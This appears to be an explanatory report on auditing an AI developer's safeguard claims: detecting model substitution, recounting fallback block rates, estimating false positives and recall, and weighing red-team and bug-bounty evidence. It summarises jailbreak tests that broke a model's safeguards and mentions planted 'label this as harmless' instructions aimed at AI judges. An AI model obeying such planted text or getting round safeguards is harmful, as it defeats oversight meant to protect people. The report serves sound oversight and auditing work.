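A better method compares many outputs from the service with many outputs from a known reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set this out in *Model Equality Testing* as a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to the reference, and then compares how similar the outputs are within each set and across the two:

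difference = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

This quantity is called the squared maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose the prompt asks for a color, and two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference answers "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30%, while the service answers "blue" 40% of the time and "green" 60%. The average similarity is 0.58 between two reference answers, 0.52 between two service answers and 0.46 between a reference answer and a service answer, so the discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. For two identical models it would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

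To check whether the difference could be noise, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference, many times over. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the idea that both sets came from the same model. For longer texts, Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple similarity measure that counts the positions at which two outputs match.

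"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" describes a test that compares a service's outputs with those of a reference model. With an average of only ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against the distortions tried, such as compressed versions of a model. Of 31 commercial services tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The test doesn't show why the outputs differ, and the cause could as easily be a changed setting or a software bug as a cheaper model.

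Later work has mostly made the problem look harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods against a provider that tries to avoid being caught. Methods based only on text worked poorly when the provider served a lightly compressed version of the right model or substituted another model for only some requests. The probabilities a model assigns to each token gave stronger evidence, but many services don't release them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test whose queries look like ordinary use, so that a provider can't easily spot the tester and respond with the genuine model. To use this test, the tester must be able to run a copy of the genuine model.

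Model substitution happens in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and nearly half of the study's identity checks failed. Resellers have a stronger motive to cheat than a developer that announces its fallbacks, so this result is weak evidence of how often Anthropic's labels are wrong.

Occasional substitution is hard to detect. If a service diverts a random 5% of requests to another model, the difference in the formula falls to 0.05², or 1/400, of its full size, and a tester would need roughly 400 times as many samples. Fable 5's fallbacks are easier to find because they cluster by subject. A tester can concentrate on questions about subjects such as virology, where nearly every answer may come from Opus.

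Nobody outside Anthropic has Fable 5's weights, but customers can sample Opus 4.8 directly, so a tester who suspects an unlabeled fallback to Opus could compare the answers with Opus's. A clear difference would be evidence against a complete fallback. Finding no difference would be some evidence for one, provided the test had enough samples to tell Fable and Opus apart on other prompts. The tester would have to collect both sets of answers through the same harness with the same settings. During Compagna's run, Cursor served a mix of Fable 5 variants with and without extended reasoning, and a careless tester could easily have mistaken one variant for another model.

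The method would have worked badly on the hidden safeguard that Anthropic used for frontier model development in the first days after launch. Under that safeguard, the answers came from a deliberately weakened Fable 5, so they wouldn't have matched Opus's. An outsider would have needed to compare them with the unweakened model's answers to the same prompts, but had no clean sample of those because the safeguard was in place from the first day of sale.

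### What outside tests cannot reach

The biggest gap in what outsiders can measure is the real mix of traffic. Testers can measure the block rate for virology questions or debugging tasks, but only the developer knows how much of each its customers send. If Anthropic published those shares by product surface, outsiders could use them to weight their own block rates and roughly check the overall rate.

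Claude Code logs every fallback, so volunteers could donate their logs and researchers could count fallbacks per session without Anthropic's involvement. If the true rate is near 5%, researchers would need about 1,800 sessions to estimate it to within one percentage point, and considerably more if many sessions came from the same people. Volunteers wouldn't be typical users, because people annoyed by fallbacks would be keener to join and companies with confidential code mostly couldn't. Such a panel could raise serious doubts about a published rate, but it couldn't replace the complete records.

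Outsiders also can't see the intent behind real requests, and in dual-use areas the text alone may not reveal it. The false-positive rate on exam questions therefore doesn't show what share of real blocks affect honest users. The developer can't be sure of intent either, but it can look at the rest of the conversation and the account's history.

Outsiders can't test a classifier after it has been replaced, so they can measure a change only if they tested the earlier version. The AI data company Mercor happened to have a baseline when Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a June score of 65.5% (±6.2 points) on the company's software engineering benchmark, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a July score of 54.8%.

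Nearly all the loss came from diagnosing faults in running systems, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores for connecting software systems fell by only 2 points, and scores on a separate benchmark of legal, banking and consulting work hardly changed. This pattern fits Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would flag more harmless debugging. Mercor didn't publish a count of fallbacks, so the link to the classifier is a plausible inference.

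Checking the reductions that Anthropic announced in August and September requires the same kind of baseline. A tester without results from before August can measure only the current rate, because customers can choose a model by name but can't ask for the classifier it had in June. The exam-question probe provides a small baseline, because its author kept the questions and the scripts. Before the August update, Fable 5 blocked 23 of the 30 questions in high-school biology and college medicine. If the 85% reduction applies to questions like these, repeating the probe on them should produce about three or four blocks.

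## How would an auditor check a reported rate against the developer's records?

An auditor with access to the developer's logs can recompute a published rate instead of estimating it from outside. The work has six steps: agreeing on criteria, testing whether the logs are complete, recounting the rate, labeling a sample of blocks, checking the controls over changes, and issuing an opinion. Accounting firms do this kind of work routinely, and one has checked Meta's figures on content moderation. No outside auditor is publicly known to have published an opinion on a fallback rate.

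This example tests Anthropic's claim that fallbacks occur in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. In an invented month, the developer's logs contain 1,000,000 sessions, 40,000 of them with at least one block.

### Turning the claim into criteria

Before counting anything, the developer and the auditor have to agree in writing on what the claim means. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote both that the safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions" and that "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all". These claims differ for programmers who haven't turned fallback on, because their blocked sessions end in refusals. If 9,000 of the 40,000 blocked sessions ended that way, the trigger rate would be 4.0% and the fallback rate 3.1%.

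Other blocks also end without a fallback. According to Bricken and colleagues, the API returns a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded, even when the customer asked for fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that attempts to extract the model's reasoning never fall back on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It is safest to count every block and report separately what happened next.

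Defining a session is harder because a coding run may start several sub-agents. When a classifier blocks one, only that one moves to Opus. A run with ten agents and one block could therefore count as one affected session out of one, or one out of ten. Either choice is defensible, provided the developer makes it before seeing the results.

Even "block" can be ambiguous. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a two-stage check on Opus 5, in which a probe reads the model's internal activations and passes anything it flags to a second model for judgment. A developer that counted the probe's flags would report a higher block rate than one that counted final decisions on the same traffic.

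The criteria for the invented month might look like this:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Session | One conversation or agent run, including its sub-agents, ending after 24 hours without a request |
| Block | A final classifier decision that stops a request or cuts off an answer |
| Fallback | A block after which a weaker model answers |
| Surfaces | Apps, coding tool and API, including sales through cloud platforms, each with its own rate |
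| Period | Sessions that start within the calendar month |
| Versions | Every model and classifier version in use, with dates |
| Exclusions | Staff traffic, the developer's own tests and the auditor's planted requests |

The developer also has to decide whether to include customers with looser safeguards, such as teams in Anthropic's verification programs, because their sessions would lower the average.

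### Are the logs complete?

A recount is only as accurate as the logs it uses, so the auditor first works out how many missing blocks would matter. For the true rate to reach 5%, the logs would have to omit blocks from 10,000 sessions they record as uneventful, a fifth of the 50,000 sessions that would then have had a block. Accountants call an error "material" if it is large enough to change a reader's conclusion.

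One test is to plant known requests. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, sends requests that are likely to trigger a block, and records the time and outcome of each. Later the auditor looks for them in the logs. If the logs were losing a fifth of all blocks at random, the chance of finding all of 14 planted blocks would be only 4.4% (0.8^14). Ruling out a 1% loss with similar confidence takes about 300 planted blocks.

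Real losses of records are unlikely to be random. A broken connection to one cloud platform could lose every block there and none elsewhere, so the auditor should plant blocks on each surface. Finding all 59 planted blocks in a surface's logs would rule out a loss of 5% or more there. The auditor should also plant harmless requests, because logs that lose uneventful sessions overstate the rate, and should include some unusual cases, such as a block halfway through an answer.

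The developer shouldn't be able to recognize the auditor's accounts, because it could then take special care over their records. But the developer may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, argue for a legal safe harbor that would protect auditors from suspension and legal reprisals. Anthropic considers how much it trusts an account when it decides what to block on Opus 5, so the same request may be blocked on one account but not on another. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the auditor only checks that the logged outcome matches what happened on screen.

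An auditor can also compare the safeguard logs with records the developer keeps for another purpose, such as billing. When a request is blocked on Fable 5 and repeated on Opus, Anthropic discounts the repeat request, because the customer would otherwise pay extra to load the same conversation into a second model. Every discount should therefore match a block in the safeguard logs.

A block may lack a discount for an innocent reason. Bricken and colleagues explain that when the customer's own software handles the fallback, the credit is available only if Anthropic had already stored part of the conversation, and the customer must use it within five minutes. The auditor also needs the billing rules that applied on the dates being checked. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for input it blocked before producing any output, but by September it was charging for some of these blocks.

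Suppose the safeguard logs contain 12,000 blocks on the API and the billing records contain 7,500 credits, of which 7,200 match a logged block. The logs include 96% of the blocks that appear in the billing records. If they include the same share of the rest, the true total is about 12,500 (12,000 / 0.96), and about 500 blocks are missing from the logs. Even if each missing block occurred in a different session, the overall rate would rise only from 4.0% to 4.05%. The auditor would ask for an explanation but would still accept the claim.

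This estimate assumes that the two records are independent. If billing and safeguard logs both copy from the same stream of events, any events lost from that stream will be missing from both logs, and the records will still match. Records held by other companies are better evidence. For every response, API customers receive a usage record listing each model involved, so a few large customers could give the auditor their own counts.

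A developer can also make its logs hard to alter. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits that entry. If the developer sends the auditor the latest hash every day, it can't later delete or rewrite an old entry without creating a mismatch with the auditor's copies. The chain can't reveal an event that the system never logged. Formats for sharing such logs between organizations are still emerging, and *AI Identity* (2026) found no single standard in broad use.

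### Recounting the rate

The auditor writes a counting program from the agreed criteria, without copying the developer's code, and runs it on the raw event records. If both the auditor's and the developer's programs find 40,000 blocked sessions, a simple programming error is unlikely. If the counts differ, the auditor and developer can review the sessions that only one program counted.

When a fallback model takes over from Fable 5, the response contains a marker at the point of the switch. Later requests that go straight to Opus have no marker, so a program that searched for markers would find most of the affected sessions but miss many of the requests that Opus answered. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend counting requests from the usage record.

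At launch, Anthropic didn't offer automatic fallback through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Customers on those platforms had to resend the request themselves, so the records contain a refusal and then a separate Opus request. Linking the two takes some guesswork, which is another reason to count blocks.

The recount covers every session, so the 4.0% has no sampling error. The auditor can also calculate a separate rate for each surface with little extra work.

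### How many of the blocks were harmless?

The recount shows whether the claim is true, but customers also want to know how often the safeguards stop legitimate work. To estimate this, the auditor freezes the list of 40,000 blocked sessions, then draws 400 of them using random numbers the developer can't predict.

Experts in cybersecurity and biology then label each session as harmful or harmless under the developer's written policy. They work separately, without seeing the classifier's score, the developer's view or each other's labels. The auditor mixes in some sessions with no blocks, so the experts can't assume that a classifier blocked something in every session they read. The criteria also need a rule for sessions with several blocks, for example that a session counts as harmless only if all of its blocks were on harmless requests.

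Suppose 300 of the 400 prove harmless. The estimate and its 95% interval are:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.75 ± 0.042

An estimated 75% of the blocked sessions were harmless, with a range of about 71 to 79%. That is about 30,000 sessions across the month, with a range of 28,300 to 31,700. A sample of 1,600 would halve the width of both ranges.

About 3% of all harmless sessions therefore contained a block. Even if the safeguards had missed 10,000 harmful sessions, this false-positive rate would rise only from 3.03% to 3.06%. Recall, however, depends almost entirely on the number of misses, and finding them requires a different sample.

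The auditor should also report how often the experts agreed. Suppose two experts each label 300 sessions harmless and agree on 352 of the 400, or 88%. They would agree on 62.5% by chance alone (0.75² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.68

That is fairly good agreement, but it leaves 48 disputed sessions. Both experts called 276 sessions harmless, so the harmless share could be from 69% to 81%, depending on how a third expert settles the disputes. This range is wider than the sampling interval. A clearer policy might narrow it, but a larger sample wouldn't.

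The result depends even more on how the policy treats the safety margin. Suppose 240 of the 300 harmless sessions involved work that the developer blocks on purpose as a safety margin, such as debugging code that closely resembles an attack, and the other 60 had nothing to do with any restricted area.

| Treatment of the margin | Wrong blocks in the sample | Share of blocked sessions (95% interval) | Estimate for the month |
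|---|---|---|---|
| Every harmless block is an error | 300 of 400 | 75% (71–79%) | 30,000 sessions |
| Blocks inside the margin are intended | 60 of 400 | 15% (11.5–18.5%) | 6,000 sessions |

A developer could cut its reported errors by four-fifths just by choosing the second definition. An auditor should publish both figures because both are useful. The 30,000 is the number of harmless sessions that the safeguards interrupted, and the 6,000 is the number in which the classifier failed to do what its designers wanted.

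Before the auditor draws the sample, the developer also has to describe the margin in terms the experts can apply. If the margin is whatever scores above the classifier's cut-off, every blocked harmless request falls inside it, and the error rate is zero by definition.

### Changes to the classifier

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least three times between June and September 2026. A rate that was correct for one month can be out of date the next. A developer could also loosen its classifiers for the audited month and tighten them afterwards.

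The auditor asks for a list of every change to the classifiers, their cut-offs, the written rules and the routing of blocked requests. For a sample of changes, the auditor checks who approved each one and what tests were done beforehand. The list won't include changes that nobody recorded, so the auditor also checks the running system. Without advance notice, the auditor asks the developer to compute a hash of the running classifier and its settings, then compares it with the hash of the approved version.

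After a serious jailbreak, a developer may need to tighten a classifier within hours. Good controls allow for this and require a review soon afterwards.

An average can also hide a change. If blocks occurred in 4.8% of sessions for the first 20 days and in 2.4% for the last ten, after an update, the monthly rate would be 4.0% with steady traffic, which matches neither period. The auditor should give a separate rate for each version.

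### The opinion

The opinion states the criteria, describes the tests, lists any problems and ends with a conclusion. The wording of the conclusion depends on the level of assurance.

For limited assurance, the auditor mainly interviews staff, reads the developer's counting code and checks whether the totals are plausible. The auditor then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the rate is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the rate is correct in all material respects, which provides a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

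The planted requests, the billing comparison, the recount and the checks on changes could together support reasonable assurance that blocks occurred in 4.0% of sessions in the invented month. The auditor might give only limited assurance on the 75% figure, because it depends on expert judgment. A developer could truthfully describe either figure as "independently audited", so readers should check which level of assurance each one received.

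If one cloud platform refused to share its records, the auditor could exclude it and say so in a qualified opinion. If the gap were large enough, the auditor should decline to give an opinion.

### Private, deleted and missing data

Blocked conversations may contain medical histories, unreleased code or, occasionally, instructions for a weapon. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list tiered access, clean rooms and time limits as ways to manage what auditors see. For a fallback audit, the people doing the counting would get event records without any text. The experts would read only the 400 sampled sessions, with names removed, on computers that data cannot leave. Removing names can make requests harder to judge, because the name of a hospital or a security firm may be the best evidence that a request was legitimate.

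The sample also has a deadline, because Anthropic deletes nearly all unflagged conversations after 30 days under its retention rule for business customers. An auditor who arrived two months late would find mostly flagged conversations, which are more likely to be harmful, and would underestimate the share of harmless blocks. The auditor can avoid this by drawing 13 or 14 sessions a day throughout the month and labeling them before the deadline. It is probably too late to label sessions for the launch figure, but a recount would still be possible if Anthropic has kept the event records.

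Some conversations never reach the developer's own storage. When customers use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider holds the retained data, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another option, announced in September, in which customers store monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the alerts. Until that option is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic discussed the design with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and the largest US banks, so the traffic missing from the developer's records may be substantial and quite different from the rest.

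By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. An auditor working from OpenAI's records might be able to count these alerts but couldn't judge whether they were right.

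The auditor can bound the effect of such gaps. Suppose customers hold the content for 6,000 of the 40,000 blocked sessions, and 75% of the other 34,000 were harmless. That gives 25,500 harmless sessions, plus anywhere from none to all of the 6,000. The harmless share of all blocked sessions is then between 64% and 79%, before accounting for sampling error. To narrow the range, the auditor could ask a random selection of these customers to label their own blocks under the same policy, then recheck some of the labels. Customer-held logs also have the advantage that the developer can't edit them.

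### Labels made by AI judges

A language model could label all 40,000 sessions without anyone reading them, which would save money and protect privacy. Anthropic has already used one to sort traffic samples for Fable 5.1's system card. However, the labeling model's mistakes could distort the result.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that Llama Guard 3, a small safety model from Meta, correctly identified 89% of safe chat messages but only 54% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would label 267 of the 300 harmless sessions in the invented sample as harmless, along with 46 of the 100 harmful ones. The share of sessions reported as harmless would be 78%, close to the true 75%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

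The judge's mistakes wouldn't cancel out in a different sample. If only 100 of the 400 sessions were harmless, the same judge would label 227 sessions harmless, and the reported rate would be 57% instead of 25%. A current frontier model would probably make fewer mistakes, although dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity may be harder to judge than toxic chat.

If experts label a random part of the sample, the auditor can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

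true share = (reported share − 0.46) / (0.89 − 0.46)

The 0.46 is the share of harmful sessions that the judge labels harmless. The correction turns 78% back into 75%, but dividing by 0.43 more than doubles any sampling error. An audit that uses a weak judge therefore needs a much larger sample to match the precision of expert labels.

Logged conversations may also contain instructions aimed at an AI that reads them, such as "label this as harmless". *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that runs inside secure hardware, and acknowledges this risk for the files the auditor inspects. In that design, the company must commit to its files before the audit starts, so it can't tailor hidden instructions to the auditor's questions. A judge from a different developer would also help, because a classifier and a judge from the same company may miss the same things.

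### Counting without seeing the logs

Secure hardware can let an auditor's program read the logs without showing them to the auditor. It does this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to see or change. The developer and the auditor first agree on a counting program. The hardware loads the program and computes its hash. The program then reads the logs and releases only the totals. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, that ties the totals to that exact program. Anyone with the program's code can check the signature and the hash.

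*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test code and questions, and neither sees the other's material. The signed results go into a public registry, where users can check whether the model they are using is one that passed.

Jin and colleagues used the same hardware to prove that a safeguard had run. Their prototype attaches an attestation to a chatbot's answer, showing that a named, publicly available safeguard processed it. The prototype detected all ten attempts to change the safeguard's code, all 100 attempts to alter the attestation, and all 100 attempts to alter the answer. The secure version took about 25 to 38% longer to run the safeguards and generate answers, and the computer it needed cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

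Such proofs would help an auditor check which classifier version was running. But the method requires the safeguard to be public, and a developer like Anthropic has good reason to keep its classifiers private, since attackers could practice on a copy. Jin and colleagues also warn against presenting their proof as evidence of safety, because a safeguard can run as promised and still miss an attack.

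Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its logs, similar to a hash, and then a proof that the reported total follows from those logs. The proof reveals nothing else about them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits, sampling for large, continuous data streams, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust it. The proofs would suit a monthly check better than a live count of every request.

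All these methods prove that the logs were counted correctly, but not that they were complete. If a developer deleted 10,000 blocks from the logs before loading them, it would get a valid proof of a false rate, so auditors still need planted requests and outside records. Secure hardware can also leak information through side channels such as timing or power use, and its users have to trust the chip maker or cloud company.

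Software updates are another difficulty, because each one changes the hash and someone has to approve the new version. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of these systems.

The closest thing to an outside recount on a live product took place at the video platform Dailymotion in 2023. Beers and Toner describe how outside researchers wrote their code on mock data, and Dailymotion ran it on real records that the researchers never saw. The researchers found that the platform's algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion had to approve the question and the code, which is reasonable for research, but in an audit the developer shouldn't be able to veto an awkward question.

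Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a secure evaluation, but it used an old public model, GPT-2, and a public set of biology questions. The run took under two hours once everything was set up. Beers and Toner expect that scaling it to the largest models will need significant engineering. Other companies use related technology for their own purposes. For example, Meta (2025) describes secure hardware with remote attestation for AI processing in WhatsApp.

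| Method | What people have tried | On a deployed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside code on private records | Dailymotion's recommendation data | Yes, but not a language model |
| Secure evaluation | Anthropic and UK AISI with GPT-2 | No |
| Proof that a safeguard ran | Jin and colleagues' chatbot on Telegram | Demonstration only |
| Zero-knowledge auditing | Research measurements | No |
| Monitoring without staff access | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with early customers | Yes, but run by the developer |

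None of these trials gave an outsider a count of blocks on a deployed frontier model. Most of that counting doesn't need new technology. Event records without text are much less sensitive than conversations, so a confidentiality agreement and a clean room would probably be enough. Secure hardware would be most useful for logs that customers hold and won't let anyone else read.

### What an internal audit function can add

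An internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez and colleagues describe such teams as standard in listed companies and financial firms. Their staff may come from the company, an outside provider or both.

An internal team could plant requests every week, compare blocked requests with billing records as the blocks occur, and draw the daily sample before the text is deleted. It could also examine details of the classifiers that a developer wouldn't show to outsiders. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about logging and access controls to stay valid longer than findings about a model's behavior, which new jailbreaks can quickly overturn. The team's tests of the logs could therefore be useful for several months, but it would need to repeat its classifier tests often.

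As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Developers had mostly commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certifications.

An internal team can't replace an outside opinion because the company pays the team and decides whether to publish its findings, and the board it reports to also benefits from a favorable rate. Customers can't tell whether the company withheld a problem the team found. An outside auditor can still build on the team's work by repeating part of it. If the internal team planted 300 blocks and found them all in the logs, the auditor might plant another 60 through accounts the team doesn't know about.

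## How would an auditor find out what the safeguards miss?

Harmful requests that get through look like ordinary traffic in the logs, so an auditor can't count them the way it counts blocks. It can search the developer's traffic for misses, plant harmful requests of its own, or hire people to attack the safeguards. All three methods give a less certain figure for recall, the share of harmful requests the safeguards catch, than the recount gave for the 4.0% block rate in the invented month.

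### Why a random sample fails

In that month, 960,000 of the 1,000,000 sessions passed without a block. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 of these at random and experts find no harmful sessions among them. If 0.1% of the passed sessions were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.999^3000). The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that at most about 0.1% of the passed sessions, or 960, were harmful. This follows the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share of cases at roughly 3/n when a sample of n contains none.

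The usefulness of that limit depends on how many harmful sessions the safeguards caught. The experts judged 10,000 of the 40,000 blocked sessions harmful, so recall is at least 10,000 / (10,000 + 960), or about 91%.

The same sample may be useless for estimating recall in a single area. Suppose 9,900 of those 10,000 sessions concerned cybersecurity and 100 concerned biology. Any number of the 960 possible misses could have been in biology, so recall there could be anywhere from 100 / (100 + 960), or about 9%, to 100%.

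A much larger sample would help, but it would be impractical to label. Limiting the possible misses to 10 sessions would take about 288,000 labels (3 × 960,000 / 10). Because that is nearly a third of all the passed sessions, an exact calculation gives a lower number, about 250,000. At ten minutes a session, labeling either number would take one expert more than 20 years of full-time work.

False alarms from labeling errors would also outnumber the real misses. If experts wrongly call one harmless session in 1,000 harmful, 288,000 labels will include about 288 false alarms, and someone has to review them all again to find the few real misses. Experts can also overlook harm. If they recognize only 80% of harmful sessions, the limit from the smaller sample rises from 960 to 1,200.

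Recall also weights every miss equally. Missing one session in which the model gives real help with a pathogen matters more than missing hundreds about scanning a public network, so the auditor should describe each miss it finds as well as count it.

### Searching where misses are likely

The auditor can find more misses with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious sessions more heavily, which is called enriched sampling. The safeguards already flag some of these sessions. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5, like Opus 5, checks for cyber misuse with a probe followed by a classifier. If the logs include both results, the auditor can sample the sessions that the probe flagged and the classifier then released.

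Suppose the invented month had 20,000 of these. The auditor labels 2,000 and finds 20 harmful ones, so the estimate for the group is 200 misses, with a 95% interval of about 120 to 310. A random sample of 2,000 from all the passed sessions would contain fewer than one of those 200 on average.

This search proves there were misses, but it does little to narrow the estimate of how many. The auditor knows about the other 940,000 sessions only from the random sample, so they could still contain about 960 more. Together, the two results put the number of misses between 120 and 1,270, and recall between about 89% and 99%.

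The developer's probes can't reliably show what they miss, so the auditor also needs other evidence. It could look at accounts the developer suspended later, or at sessions linked to attacks that victims reported. Anthropic says it also analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact, which should reveal some sessions the classifiers missed.

An auditor could roughly estimate the total number of harmful sessions the safeguards missed by using another company's detector. Suppose the detector searches the 960,000 passed sessions, and experts confirm that 300 of the ones it flags are harmful. The auditor also runs it on the 100 blocked sessions that the experts had already labeled harmful, and it flags 80 of them. If it also flags 80% of the harmful sessions that passed, there were about 375 of those (300 / 0.8), and the safeguards' recall is about 96%.

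But the second detector is probably worse at catching disguised sessions, because a disguise that fooled one classifier may well fool another. If it catches only 40% of them, there were 750 misses and recall is 93%. The estimate of 375 misses is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Planting harmful requests

The auditor can count misses directly among requests it wrote itself. Suppose it sends 500 harmful requests from ordinary accounts and the classifiers block 475. Recall on this set is 95%, with an uncertainty interval of about 93% to 97%, and the work takes days.

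The weakness of this method is that the measured recall depends on which requests the auditor chooses. If the classifiers catch 99% of plainly worded requests and 50% of disguised ones, recall is 94% when one request in ten is disguised and 75% when half are. The auditor doesn't know what mix real attackers send, so it should report recall separately for each type.

Planting harmful requests is also risky, because every miss gives the auditor a harmful answer. In cybersecurity, testers can use vulnerabilities that vendors patched long ago, on isolated machines, but biology has no equivalent of a patch. The auditor could cut off each answer after the first few lines, but would then record a miss for some answers that the classifier would have stopped later.

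### Fixed tests and their limits

Adversarial testing is meant to show how the safeguards would hold up against someone who keeps trying and changes their approach when blocked, as real attackers do. Last month's traffic and a list of planted requests can't show this.

The simplest method is to send every model the same fixed set of prompts. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 describes a test in which an outside partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. The post doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't tell how high the true compliance rate could be. Zero out of 30 requests would leave room for a rate of up to about 10%, and zero out of 3,000 for up to about 0.1%.

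Some developers report accuracy, the share of all conversations a classifier sorts correctly, instead of recall. A classifier for nuclear topics that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration distinguished concerning conversations from benign ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. On a test set that is half harmful, 96% accuracy could mean a recall of 92% with no false positives, or a recall of 100% with 8% of benign conversations wrongly flagged. If 0.2% of conversations in real traffic were harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate but miss every harmful conversation.

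Fixed tests make it possible to compare developers. The security company F5 (2026) added sixteen models to its index in August, with Fable 5 entering at the top for security and xAI's Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A ranking like this can show that one company's safeguards resist known attacks better than another's, but not how many harmful requests either company lets through. Developers can also train against well-known attacks.

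### Bounties and red teams

People who adapt their attacks to what they see are a harder test of safeguards. A developer can run a bug bounty, which pays anyone who finds a way past its safeguards, or hire a red team of experts to attack them. The most serious flaw either can find is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarizes the main prelaunch tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

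| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on specific tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited one Firefox vulnerability |
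| UK AISI, using the launch version of Fable 5 | About two days | Broke the safeguards for single requests, then for some multi-step actions, but completed no long attack |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | 5.4% success, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |

The bounty's finding of no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the rule of three, it is consistent with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours, or about one for every 330 hours of similar work. Ten people working full time could put in 330 hours in a week.

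The participants may not have worked very intensively during those hours either. They made an attempt every 36 seconds on average, so many attempts must have been automated or close copies of one another. A bounty also attracts only people who think the reward is worth their time, and someone with a powerful jailbreak might prefer to use it rather than report it.

UK AISI's test shows how much the results of an audit depend on who does the testing. Within a few hours, its experts had a jailbreak that worked for single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, they had extended it to multi-step actions, which Anthropic's launch post describes as progress toward a universal jailbreak. UK AISI warned against using the short time to judge how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with others, because the testing window was compressed and it had needed to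 adapt its methods substantially.

That warning is reasonable, and it applies equally to the bounty. A thousand hours of work by one group can't be compared with two days by another unless both have the same tasks, the same access and the same definition of success.

Earlier results also suggest caution in interpreting a long run of failed attacks. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's defenses had withstood more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI developed a new method of attacking closed models, whose internal parameters attackers can't see. The earlier testing measured resistance to the methods known at the time.

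Government testers have found weaknesses in other models' safeguards too. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of the classifiers it used on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Their testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after the models' release, so testing only before launch isn't enough. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also lists multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

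### Effort as a measure

Anthropic's stated goal is to make jailbreaks so slow and difficult that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It doesn't claim that its safeguards are unbreakable. An auditor can test that goal more directly than they can measure recall, by measuring how much work an attack takes and how soon the developer notices it.

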